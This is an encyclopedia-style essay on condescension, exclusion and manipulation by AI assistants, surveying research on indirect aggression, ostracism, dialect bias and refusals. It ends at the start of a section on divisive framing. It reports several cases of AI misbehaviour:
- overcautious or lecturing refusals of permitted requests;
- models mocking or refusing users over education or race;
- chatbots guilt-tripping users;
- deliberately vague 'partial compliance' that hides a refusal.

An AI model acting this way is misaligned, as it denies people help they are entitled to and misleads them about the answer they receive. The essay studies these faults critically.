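# Belittling, exclusion and manipulation by AI assistants

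## What subtle social harm means and how assistants are trained and checked

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Companion chatbots use the same technology, but people turn to them as friends, partners or confidants. Both can do subtle social harm, which damages a person's standing, self-respect, relationships or free choice through how the program addresses them, without slurs, insults or threats. Some researchers call it relational or covert harm. It includes condescension (addressing someone as less able, informed or stable than they are), exclusion (ignoring people, or treating them as outside the intended audience) and divisive framing (describing people or a dispute in a way that sets one side against another). It also includes manipulation, which means influencing someone by getting round their judgment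 instead of giving them reasons, commonly by guilt-tripping them. The harm may fall on the user or on someone the user asks about, such as a sister or colleague.

Suppose a bakery owner tells an assistant that she has gone through her lease and that her landlord has overcharged her by £1,140 for maintenance. She asks for help wording a letter. The assistant replies: "It's wonderful that you're taking an interest in this! Leases can be very confusing, and it's easy to get upset about numbers. Is there someone you trust who could look at it with you before you do anything?"

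This invented reply contains no rude words, but it treats the baker as confused and upset when she wasn't confused and never said she was upset. It praises her for something any business owner has to do, suggests she get help from someone more capable, and doesn't give her the letter. Someone who had written in tears because they couldn't understand the bill might find the same reply kind. If the baker's sums were wrong, the assistant could have taken her seriously by telling her so ("your total leaves out the credit from March"), though she might have liked that even less.

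### Indirect aggression, the human model

Psychologists have studied similar conduct between people for decades under the name indirect aggression. Forrest's doctoral thesis, *Individual differences in the social expression of aggression*, traces the modern work to a Finnish group around Kaj Björkqvist, which began interviewing schoolchildren in the late 1980s about rumours, snubs and leaving people out. Björkqvist explains the behaviour as an attempt to cause the most hurt at the least risk to oneself. Indirect aggression is low risk because the victim often can't tell who did it, or whether anyone did anything.

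A parallel line of research in the United States uses the term relational aggression. *The Personality Context of Relational Aggression* (Reardon, Tackett and Lynam, 2017) defines it as behaviour "intended to damage the victim's social status or interpersonal relationships" through manipulation or exclusion, such as spreading rumours or threatening to stop talking to a friend.

The kind closest to the baker's case is rational-appearing aggression, a term from the Finnish group's studies of university employees. It means cutting down someone's chances to speak, criticising them, or questioning their judgment while appearing reasonable.

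Forrest wanted a way to measure indirect aggression in adults. She interviewed 12 people, sorted the incidents they described into types, and turned these into 35 questions about how often each thing happens. Of the 588 students who answered, half reported what they had done to others and half what others had done to them. She then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questions people tend to answer alike, and kept 25 questions in three groups. These became the Indirect Aggression Scales:

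- **Social exclusion** (10 questions) covers leaving someone out of activities, withholding information that the rest of a group has, and turning other people against them.
- **Malicious humour** (9 questions) covers sarcasm, name-calling, practical jokes and making someone look stupid.
- **Guilt induction** (6 questions) covers emotional blackmail, undue pressure, pretending to be hurt, and using a relationship to change someone's decision.

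Some groups of these behaviors carry over to AI assistants much more fully than others. Guilt induction carries over almost completely because it requires only two parties and words. A companion chatbot can induce guilt by telling a departing user how lonely it will be.

Social exclusion is harder to apply to assistants because most of the questions about it assume a group of friends or colleagues, and an assistant talking to one person has no group to exclude them from. It can still withhold information, make someone feel that they don't fit in, or answer as though no one expected people like them to ask. It can also turn people against each other through the user.

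Malicious humour applies least to assistants. Four of its nine questions are about acts in public or in front of others, and name-calling is an open insult, so it falls outside subtle harm. The questions about sarcasm and making someone look stupid still apply.

The scale has no question on belittling. Forrest started with one but dropped it because it didn't fit reliably with either the humour questions or the guilt questions. People reporting their own conduct answered it in line with the humour questions, while people reporting as targets answered it in line with the guilt questions. A question about making someone feel inferior was also dropped. These were sensible choices for a questionnaire about people, but they mean the scale offers little help with condescension by assistants, which was the problem with the reply to the baker.

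Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *When Cyber Aggression Prediction Meets BERT on Social Media*, gave the scale's version for aggressors to users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and asked them to answer according to how they treated their contacts there. So the categories can apply to conduct that is mostly text, though the aggressors in this study were still people, with contacts in common and reputations to damage.

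### Harm as a failure of respect

Developers commonly aim for assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless, and they have mostly taken "harmless" to mean keeping toxic, biased or false statements out of the output. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) object that this considers only the content of sentences. The same sentence can be tactful in one situation and insulting in another, so they propose evaluating how a system treats a particular person in a particular exchange.

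They distinguish three ways of doing harm. In the first, the interaction hurts the user directly. This can be overt, as with slurs and tactless remarks about someone's flaws, or covert, where the words seem neutral or even friendly but offend in context. Their covert examples include unnecessary help, patronising flattery and an app that announces "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" In the second, the interaction does harm by influencing what the user does, either through false information or through manipulation ("Why are you ignoring me?"). The third kind builds up over a relationship. A user may shrug off one dismissive answer, but not the tenth repetition of a mistake they have already corrected. Subtle social harm, as defined above, covers the covert, manipulative and cumulative cases. It excludes slurs and plain misinformation, such as telling someone that a poisonous plant is edible.

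What ties these together, for Alberts and colleagues, is respect. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall between admiring someone's merits and giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person. Only the second kind is due to everybody. They then make it concrete with findings from psychology that people do worse, in motivation and in wellbeing, when others undermine their sense of autonomy, competence or connection. Out of this come three duties:

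- To affirm the user's **autonomy**, a system should not manipulate them, act for them without permission, or treat them as a demographic label.
- To affirm their **competence**, it should avoid baby-talk, let them negotiate how difficult the language is, and wait for them to ask before giving extra help.
- To affirm their **self-worth**, it should not brush off what they say, and it should express regret only if it will actually behave differently afterwards.

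The lease reply breaks the second duty and probably the third. The duties explain why it is wrong, which a list of forbidden words can't. But some of them are too broad if taken literally. An assistant that notices a dangerous drug interaction in a question about something else should mention it, even if the user didn't ask. Alberts and colleagues seem aware of this, since they offer the duties as prompts for thinking about context and not as fixed rules. The duties alone therefore can't separate good unrequested help from patronising help, because the difference also depends on what the user already knew and what was at stake.

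### Whether the harm needs an intention

One objection is that an assistant may not intend anything, while some definitions of social harm require intent. Reardon and colleagues include the word "intended" in their definition, and Forrest counted an act as aggression only where there was "apparent intent" to cause harm. On this view, if the assistant intended nothing, its reply to the baker was not condescending.

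Respect raises the same problem, since it seems odd to accuse a program of failing to respect someone if it can't respect anyone. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, takes respect for a conversation partner to be a disposition to give their goals proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. The paper argues that in a joint undertaking we owe respect to anyone who respects us, and that since we don't owe it to present language models, they don't respect us. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) similarly argues that chatbots have neither the linguistic nor the moral agency that a genuine apology requires.

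The philosopher Babushkina holds that a robot can be disrespectful only by revealing the attitudes of the people responsible for it. Alberts and colleagues answer that this account suits machines whose behaviour someone designed step by step, but fits language models poorly, because they produce new sentences that their designers cannot fully control. The assistant could have given that reply even if nobody at the company looks down on bakers. In their view, how a user feels treated matters morally in itself, regardless of the assistant's "actual capacity to intend offence".

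Some evidence suggests that people do react this way. In earlier research by Alberts, people described self-checkout machines that shamed them in public for failing to scan properly. They knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend, but still talked about how the machine had treated them. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) showed 28 non-experts an invented chat in which a user asks for a confidence boost after a rough day. The AI starts with tough love and ends by suggesting that the user may be a flop whom others find exhausting. It was one of seven such chats, each built around a different moral violation. The interviewees mentioned bad behaviour fairly rarely when talking about AI in general, and more readily when they had specific conduct to judge. The sample is small, and the remarks in this chat are much harsher than anything in the lease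 reply. Still, the interviews suggest that people will judge a machine's conduct, rightly or not, without first settling whether it has a mind.

A better argument, to my knowledge of how people behave, would start from the human cases.

The philosopher Adam Cureton, whom Alberts and colleagues cite, describes people who address a disabled adult in a slow, high baby voice, or speak to her caregiver instead of to her. They may well mean to be kind, but they still belittle her. Condescension and exclusion don't require malice, even between humans. Because indirect aggression does by definition, there is a reason to borrow its list of behaviours without using the word "aggression".

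The reply is weakest where it relies on feelings. An accurate correction can humiliate a user without wronging them, while manipulation works best on someone who doesn't notice it. A user may also feel respected by sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with them beyond what the facts support. If an assistant tells a man that his sister is toxic, she never sees the conversation and feels nothing until he stops phoning her. Hurt feelings are evidence of harm, but the test also has to cover whether the assistant's response fits what the person said and asked for, and how it affects their choices and relationships.

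Dropping intention also makes harm harder to judge. Between people, intention helps to separate teasing from cruelty and a single slip from a sustained campaign. Without it, we have to rely on context, repetition and how a reasonable person would take the remark, and reasonable people differ. The reply also leaves open who should answer for the harm. Babushkina's view looks stronger on this point, since a company chooses how to train and check its assistant even if it doesn't choose each sentence.

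### How developers train and screen an assistant

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run a neural network over a very large collection of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, patient or sneering, because people write both. Developers usually then show it examples of the conversations they want. Preference training follows, and adjusts the model towards replies that people, or models standing in for them, preferred. In a common version, raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to score replies as the raters would, and training adjusts the assistant's weights towards replies that score well. Almotahari describes the aim of this later stage as alignment with our values.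 Raters supply something narrower, a choice between replies, often to somebody else's question, so a rater who isn't the baker might like the warm tone of the lease reply.

Developers use three main kinds of screening tool to test models before release, filter training data or check live conversations. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for rudeness, insults, threats or attacks on identity. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories, such as violence or self-harm, and developers can set it to block whatever it labels unsafe. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to rate or label another model's output. It is the most flexible of the three because developers can prompt it to check for anything, including whether a reply talks down to the user, but its answer depends on how they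 word the question. What each tool can detect also depends on how much of the conversation it receives. Without the baker's message, even a careful human reader would find little to object to in the lease reply, and a harm that builds up over months won't appear in any single reply.

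## Condescension and belittling

According to *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019), condescension occurs when a speaker assumes a higher standing than the listener and the listener doesn't accept it. The same words can be friendly between friends but highly condescending from a customer to a shop clerk. Condescending remarks may even contain praise, and people often make them without noticing. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) adds that even human judges often find such language hard to spot.

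An assistant isn't anybody's customer or boss, so "higher standing" here usually means that the assistant sounds better informed or calmer than the user. In the lease reply, the assistant treated the baker as both ignorant and upset.

The listener's half of the definition has more problems. If condescension requires the listener to object, nobody can condescend to a person who has come to believe they are stupid and so doesn't object, which seems wrong. A listener can also object to an assumption that is true. It works better to drop this requirement and ask whether the speaker assumes a higher position and underrates the listener. An assistant usually can't know how able or informed someone is, so in practice the test is whether its reply fits what the person has said and asked for.

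Several kinds of reply can sting without failing that test. "Your total is wrong" is blunt, but one colleague might say it to another. A correction that comes with its reason ("you've left out the March credit") is better, because the baker can check it. Simplification is fine when someone asks for it. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes a rubric for tone that defines a patronising reply as one that helps but "assumes low competence". One of its examples is "Let me explain this in the simplest possible way", which would be fine in reply to a request to explain inflation to a nine-year-old.

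Concern is warranted when a user gives reason for it, such as writing that they haven't slept for four days and can't see the point of going on, but being old is not a reason. *GrandGuard* (2026), a set of safeguards for older people's conversations with chatbots, prohibits "elderspeak", which means talking to old people as if they were toddlers. It allows chatbots to say plainly that hearing loss is common at the user's age.

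### Hard cases

Suppose a cardiologist asks an assistant to tidy up a patient handout that gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug, and the assistant points out the error. The assistant is claiming to be right about one number, which isn't the same as claiming a higher position. The cardiologist may well think that a chatbot shouldn't correct a cardiologist, and then both of Wang and Potts's assumptions would seem to be present. The correction would become condescending if the assistant also explained what a maximum dose is or suggested that the cardiologist talk to a doctor. Keeping quiet out of deference to the job title would be sycophancy and would put patients at risk.

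Defining a term nobody asked about is usually harmless, because the assistant doesn't know who is reading and an expert can read a few words of explanation in about a second. It can be condescending if the user has already shown that they know the term. If the baker had written two paragraphs on how her landlord divides up the service charge, and the assistant had begun its reply by telling her what a service charge is, she'd have good reason to feel talked down to. Saying "don't worry, lots of people find this confusing" is also more condescending than putting a definition in brackets, because the assistant is then assuming that this reader is lost, not just that some readers haven't met the word.

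Calming a user who isn't upset is a much clearer fault, because the assistant has misjudged how well the person is coping. The mistake is partly excusable, since mood is hard to read from text and people who are struggling do ask practical questions. But in most of these conversations the assistant could answer the question first and see what the person says next.

Someone who asks an assistant to roast their dating profile gets insults but no condescension, because they chose the terms and can end it when they like. Their permission to mock the profile doesn't extend to the divorce they mentioned last week. Refusing the roast on the grounds that they deserve kindness might well be more condescending, since it treats an adult who wanted a joke as too fragile to hear one.

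### ChatGPT and the users who weren't upset

In late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT users began to complain that one of its models, GPT-5.2 Instant, kept trying to calm them down. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, the model told people to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", and opened answers with "First of all — you're not broken". Users on Reddit said they felt "infantilized" because it treated ordinary questions as signs of panic. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

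OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), conceded that the previous model, GPT‑5.2, could come across as "overbearing" or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", which is close to a definition of condescension. The announcement included both models' replies to a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT‑5.2 began by assuring the user that they weren't broken and later added that none of its explanations made them unlovable, though the user hadn't suggested they were either.

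GPT-5.3's reply is better, but it keeps much of the reassurance, either in the third person or later in the reply. According to its opening sentence, smart, attractive people struggle with dating there too, and it's "not usually because there's something wrong with them". The reply later includes "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". The improvement is therefore smaller than OpenAI suggested when it praised the reply for jumping straight into the answer without the unnecessary reassurance.

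OpenAI called faults of tone "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". This is plausible because benchmarks usually score whether an answer is correct or dangerous, and adding "you're not broken" changes neither. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the model invented 26.8% fewer facts on high-stakes questions when it could search the web, but for tone it gave pairs of example replies instead of figures.

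That left OpenAI relying on complaints, which are also incomplete. Someone who leaves a chat feeling slightly stupid may never post about it, and someone who found the reassurance kind has no reason to. The complaints show that the fault existed and bothered enough people for OpenAI to act, but not what share of conversations it affected.

Independent tests of the new tone are scarce. In TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*, a reviewer gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 the same five prompts. When told "I just burned my toast", GPT-5.2 replied that "One burnt slice of toast does not define your life or your abilities". GPT-5.3 said that burning toast happens to everyone, then gave much the same advice and suggested a new toaster. The reviewer found GPT-5.3 more concise and less heavy-handed, but still full of soothing asides. One person's opinion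 of a handful of replies is weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI's own San Francisco example shows the same thing.

### Who gets talked down to

People who complain on Reddit are mostly fluent, confident users. Some researchers have instead studied whether assistants condescend more to groups that people already look down on.

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. The researchers collected about 50 everyday messages in each variety from letters, text messages and social media, and had GPT-3.5 reply to them. Native speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales for nine qualities, including condescension, demeaning content, warmth and respect.

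Replies to the eight non-standard varieties were rated on average 15% worse for condescension, 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping and 9% worse for understanding the message. Replies to each of the eight were rated more condescending than replies to either standard variety, and those to Jamaican and Singaporean English were rated the most condescending. The percentages compare average ratings, not the share of replies that were condescending, and a 15% gap is well under one point on a five-point scale.

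Oddly, raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties about 10% *more* respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may hear standard English as respectful in itself, and nearly everyone got replies in standard English. GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of Standard American English, but between 2% and 16% of those of the eight other varieties. The result is less odd if a reply can be both polite and condescending, as the example of the customer and the clerk suggests. These replies would also have passed a check for politeness.

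The size of the gap is uncertain because a different group of people rated each variety, and some groups may give harsher scores. The messages also differed in kind, since the Singaporean ones were texts and the Kenyan ones were letters. Still, it is unlikely that all eight groups erred in the same direction.

When the researchers told the models to match the style of each user's message, condescension didn't change significantly and stereotyping got worse. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

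In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave models 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about common misconceptions and the rest about science. They put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Opus all answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker.

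Only Claude 3 Opus talked down to people to any great extent. It refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those given to less educated users, but in under 1% of those given to highly educated users. In one refusal, Claude said that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered such questions correctly for other users, so it withheld the answer only because of an assumption about villagers. In other replies, it openly mocked users by imitating broken English or a comic rural accent.

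The 43.74% is a share of refusals, not of all replies. If it held for the group that Claude refused most often, about one in twenty of all replies to that group would have been condescending or mocking, which is still a lot. But the biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit, and hardly anyone introduces themselves this way before asking a science question. Users may not need to, though, because assistants can now remember personal details from earlier conversations.

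Many readers learned of the study only in February 2026, when MIT News covered it in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. More recent research mostly measures things related to condescension rather than condescension itself. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had language models answer questions written in the styles of different invented people and found that accuracy varied with the person's education and native language, but it didn't examine tone.

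*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the closest follow-up, collected over 24,000 replies from two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. In some prompts the user stated a race or nationality, and in others the instructions were in dialect. Qwen never refused anyone, while Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were White. That gap almost vanished when the user wrote in African American English without stating a race.

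Very few of these 1,743 refusals were lectures. Only 38 were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías didn't measure condescension, but they did notice a reply to a Black sales executive that finished a sentence about Algerian anarchism and then added "Good luck with your sales work", while the reply to a White sales executive only finished the sentence. They call this the "Chaperone Effect". One pleasantry is weak evidence for an effect, but remarks like this are the right thing to count when measuring condescension.

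Other studies test how models judge a writer. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 16 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as less intelligent. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard English with the same meaning. So recent models still produce the negative judgments that underlie condescension. Repeating Fleisig's ratings with current models could show whether these judgments come through in their replies.

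The evidence on disabled users is mixed. In *AccessEval* (2025), models' replies to questions that mentioned a disability were worse in quality and more negative in tone than replies to neutral versions of the questions. Tone worsened most for hearing impairments. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which disabled people called models' explanations of ableism "cold, calculated, and condescending". But in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants preferred GPT-4o's explanations of ableist language to ones written by trained disabled people. They liked the consistency and accessible style of GPT-4o's explanations, though they also valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

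### Refusals that accuse or lecture

An assistant can also talk down to someone morally, by assuming worse of them than they have given it reason to. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 replied that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, since that might "meaningfully increase weapon effectiveness", and offered to work with fictional numbers instead. GPT-5.3 asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind.

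People usually soften a refusal by apologising, hedging or blaming circumstances. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used research on these habits to classify how language models refuse. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. They then had another model, GPT-5.5, label the 3,200 replies, after checking its labels against human ones on a sample of 100.

The models refused 77% of the time. In 70% of these refusals, they called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. They gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0–4%.

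The 70% is not a rate of condescension. One request was about where to stab someone to paralyse them, and anyone who sends that can't reasonably object to a reply that assumes bad intentions. Giving a moral reason may even be more respectful than citing a policy, because it treats the user as someone who can weigh reasons.

The findings on suicide and self-harm are more worrying. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude, but about 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, even though the models were more sympathetic here than on any other topic. Elsewhere, sympathetic replies sometimes implied judgment too. Claude Sonnet 3.7's answer to the stabbing question included a suggestion to see a mental health professional, in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues see this as treating bad intentions as a symptom, which can be as judgmental as open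 disapproval. They warn against "moral condescension" towards users, but they studied only the replies and didn't ask anyone how it felt to receive them.

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate 3,840 replies. The ratings depended heavily on how the model responded and almost not at all on the user's motive. People disliked flat refusals most and minded refusals with an explanation somewhat less. The best-liked alternative was partial compliance, which gives general information on the topic, leaves out anything usable and never mentions that it is refusing. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

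These ratings measured things like frustration and satisfaction. They are a poor guide to what an assistant ought to do, because participants were happiest when the model simply complied, even when they were playing someone malicious. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as "deliberately vague", so the user gets a worse answer without being able to tell, a problem that a single exchange won't reveal. If the concern is treating people as incapable, this seems worse than an honest refusal.

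*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. One regular ChatGPT user said she had come to prefer flat refusals because the gentler kind was "camouflaged" and she could no longer tell when the safeguards were active. She didn't enjoy the flat refusals either, and said the first one she received had made her feel ashamed.

Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people and interviewed six chatbot users and ten mental health professionals. One user had told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him, though a couple never used to. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid," he told the interviewers, and he called such advice "infantilizing". Another user, a disabled woman who preferred flat refusals, saw "a lot of ableism" in suggestions such as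 taking a walk outside, and said they can cause more distress.

People react similarly to chatbots that set out to improve them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a chatbot that tried to persuade Reddit users with a record of toxic comments to be more civil. Several of them called it condescending, and stories and reminders about good behaviour often made the reaction worse. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports complaints from Reddit users that ChatGPT blamed them for its own limitations.

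### When protection is worth the offence

Some people will think all this is too delicate. In their view, a little condescension is justified because an assistant can't see who is typing. If it gives a crisis line to a thousand people who don't need it and one who does, it briefly irritates the thousand but may save that one person's life.

The professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly reasoned like this. One cited the principle of doing no harm and thought the assistant should defer to human help, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take what it writes. One user came round to the same opinion. ChatGPT had made him angry and sad by telling him to seek help, but looking back he thought it "did the right thing". (He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.)

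The survey gives this view a little support. Participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term ones, so people expected the effects to improve over time, but only to about the scale's midpoint of 4. Even professionals, who rated refusals higher than users did, averaged only 4.07. The examples came mainly from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, so typical refusals may rate higher.

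The argument also assumes that people take the advice, but a reply that offends them might fail to protect them. One interviewee responded to ChatGPT's refusals by moving to Gemini. A professional worried that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tested how people respond to different styles of chatbot feedback. One participant felt so shamed by a reply that they said they would probably not eat after reading it.

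An assistant can usually protect someone without belittling them. "Taking those two together can stop your breathing" is a better warning than "please be careful, I'm worried about you", and the assistant has to assume only that the reader would want to know. Tang's participants suggested that the assistant ask what someone means before refusing, blame its own limits instead of the user, and let people choose between a crisis phone line and a text line. One professional said that clinicians raise their level of concern in steps, asking whether the person has a plan, then whether they have the means to carry it out, then whether they have tried before. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether better wording leads more people to get help.

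Even then, some people will be offended, because people in danger sometimes deny it. If a man writes about giving away his belongings, the assistant should ask whether he is thinking of killing himself, even though the question may insult him. Unlike the person with the burnt toast, he has given it a reason to ask.

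## Exclusion and turning people against each other

Condescension affects a person's relationship with the assistant. An assistant can also harm relationships between people by leaving someone out or turning people against each other. The person it harms may not be in the conversation.

### What counts as exclusion

The most obvious way to exclude someone is to ignore them. An assistant in a work chat might build on two colleagues' suggestions and never respond to a third's. An assistant can also exclude someone while answering them, by wrongly assuming what kind of person they are. For example, a woman who is marrying a woman might ask for help with her wedding speech and get a draft that thanks her husband. An assistant can also refuse someone help that it gives other people, or give them a worse version of it.

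People can't always tell when an assistant treats them worse than others. The third colleague can scroll up and see the replies the others got, but someone who is refused help may not know that the assistant would have helped a different person. Haq and Saldías compared thousands of replies and found that Gemma 3 refused users who said they were Black more often than users who said they were White, a pattern no single user could have seen.

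Some conduct looks like exclusion but isn't. If a tax assistant handles only Irish returns and says so at the start, users have little to complain about. An assistant that refuses the same request from everyone may be annoying, but it isn't excluding anyone. A wrong guess is also forgivable if the assistant drops it once the user corrects it. But if a bride mentions her wife and the assistant's next draft still includes a husband, it is treating her as an exception who has to explain herself each time.

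### Left out by a computer

Psychologists call ignoring and excluding someone ostracism. Williams (2007) points out in *Ostracism* that it often comes with no explanation or open hostility, so it is natural to study it alongside other subtle harms. The standard experiment is a computer game called Cyberball. Participants believe they are throwing a ball with two or three other people online. The researchers tell them the game is only an exercise in picturing a scene, so it doesn't matter who catches the ball. Excluded players get the ball once or twice at the beginning and then watch the others throw it to each other, usually until the game reaches 30 to 50 throws.

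People excluded from Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game, report lower self-esteem and less sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with a total of 11,869 participants and found an average difference between excluded and included players of more than 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

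Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to weaken the experience of exclusion until it stopped hurting. Participants who believed they were playing against a computer felt about as bad as those who believed they were playing with humans. In a second study, telling some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script didn't reduce the hurt either.

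Williams explains this as a false alarm. For most of human history, losing one's group could mean death, so it was safer to react to every hint of exclusion and work out afterwards whether it was real. One brain-scanning experiment in his review fits this account. A region associated with physical pain became more active even when participants thought they were missing out only because their computer hadn't connected yet. (The same region also responds when events don't match expectations, so the scan isn't conclusive.)

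Later results make the effect look less automatic. When researchers removed the human features from a game like Cyberball and stopped asking people to picture the scene, participants reported no distress unless they began to think the players had a will of their own. Hartgerink and colleagues found that circumstances could change even the earliest reactions, although Williams had expected them to have nearly no effect at that stage. In *Who Ignores You Matters*, an experiment with 117 people in a manufacturing setting, exclusion hurt most when it came from a human coworker and least when it came from an industrial robot. Participants thought that the human disliked them and that the robot had a programming problem.

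A chatbot has more human features than a Cyberball player, since it converses, says "I" and may remember the user's name. But it rarely leaves someone out as those players did, because a chatbot talking to one person answers every message and has nobody else to favor. The closest match would be the assistant in the work chat, or a voice assistant that responds to everyone in a household except the grandmother with a strong accent.

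The experiments are mainly useful as evidence against the objection that nobody could feel left out by something they know is a program. They involve no conversation, measure feelings only within minutes of the exclusion, and don't show how often chatbots leave people out.

### Whom the assistant expects

The wedding speech is an example of what *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) calls an exclusionary norm. The report, written mostly at DeepMind, sorts the dangers of language models into 21 risks. A model reproduces an exclusionary norm when it treats a narrow category as the standard one, for example by assuming that anyone called Max is male or that a family is a father, a mother and a child. This can "deny or burden identities who differ".

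The burden is usually small on each occasion. A widower who uses an assistant to write to his daughter's school may have to delete "my wife and I" and explain that his wife is dead. This takes ten seconds, but he may have to do this every few weeks for years.

Pretraining makes such assumptions likely, because if most families in the training text have two parents, guessing two parents will usually be right. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the assumptions to training text that overrepresents some groups, but the most common case would still be the best guess even if the text were perfectly representative.

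Some assumptions are also unavoidable. An assistant that asked who the user lives with before suggesting a family dinner would be tiresome, and many people would find the question intrusive. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to use a broader term such as "your partner" where it works just as well, ask when the answer depends on the detail, and otherwise guess and accept correction. Weidinger and colleagues identified the problem but illustrated it with invented dialogues, so their report does not measure how often current assistants get this wrong.

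They also warned that attempts to remove toxic speech could make models worse for some groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had tested this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. GPT-2 was an early OpenAI model that continued text but wasn't a chat assistant. One method trained it further on non-toxic comments, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and the last produced ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

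The researchers then measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a given text, on non-toxic tweets. Some were in what the study calls White-Aligned English, some said the same things in African American English, and others contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. With the other method, the gap between dialects grew as steering got stronger. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on African American English than on White-Aligned English, and under strong detoxification it was almost 400 times higher.

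Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. They found that all four methods reduced toxicity, but the writing was worse when the tweet was in African American English, and every detoxified model tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues traced this to the comments used to teach the methods what was toxic. Raters who didn't know African American English had often marked harmless sentences as toxic. Many of the truly toxic comments attacked minorities, so they contained the minorities' names. The methods therefore learned to avoid the dialect and the names along with the insults. Microsoft's chatbot Zo had a similar fault. It could discuss Christianity but not Islam, presumably because someone meant to protect Muslims from abuse.

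GPT-2 is obsolete, so these numbers don't apply to current assistants. The same problem can still arise wherever a filter learns from biased labels. Fleisig and colleagues found that ChatGPT's models gave worse replies to non-standard dialects. Some of the reward models used in preference training are also biased against African American Language.

### Divisive framing and honest bad news

Divisive framing sets the user, or one group, against others. A lot of honest advice also makes people think worse of each other, so that effect isn't enough to identify divisive framing.

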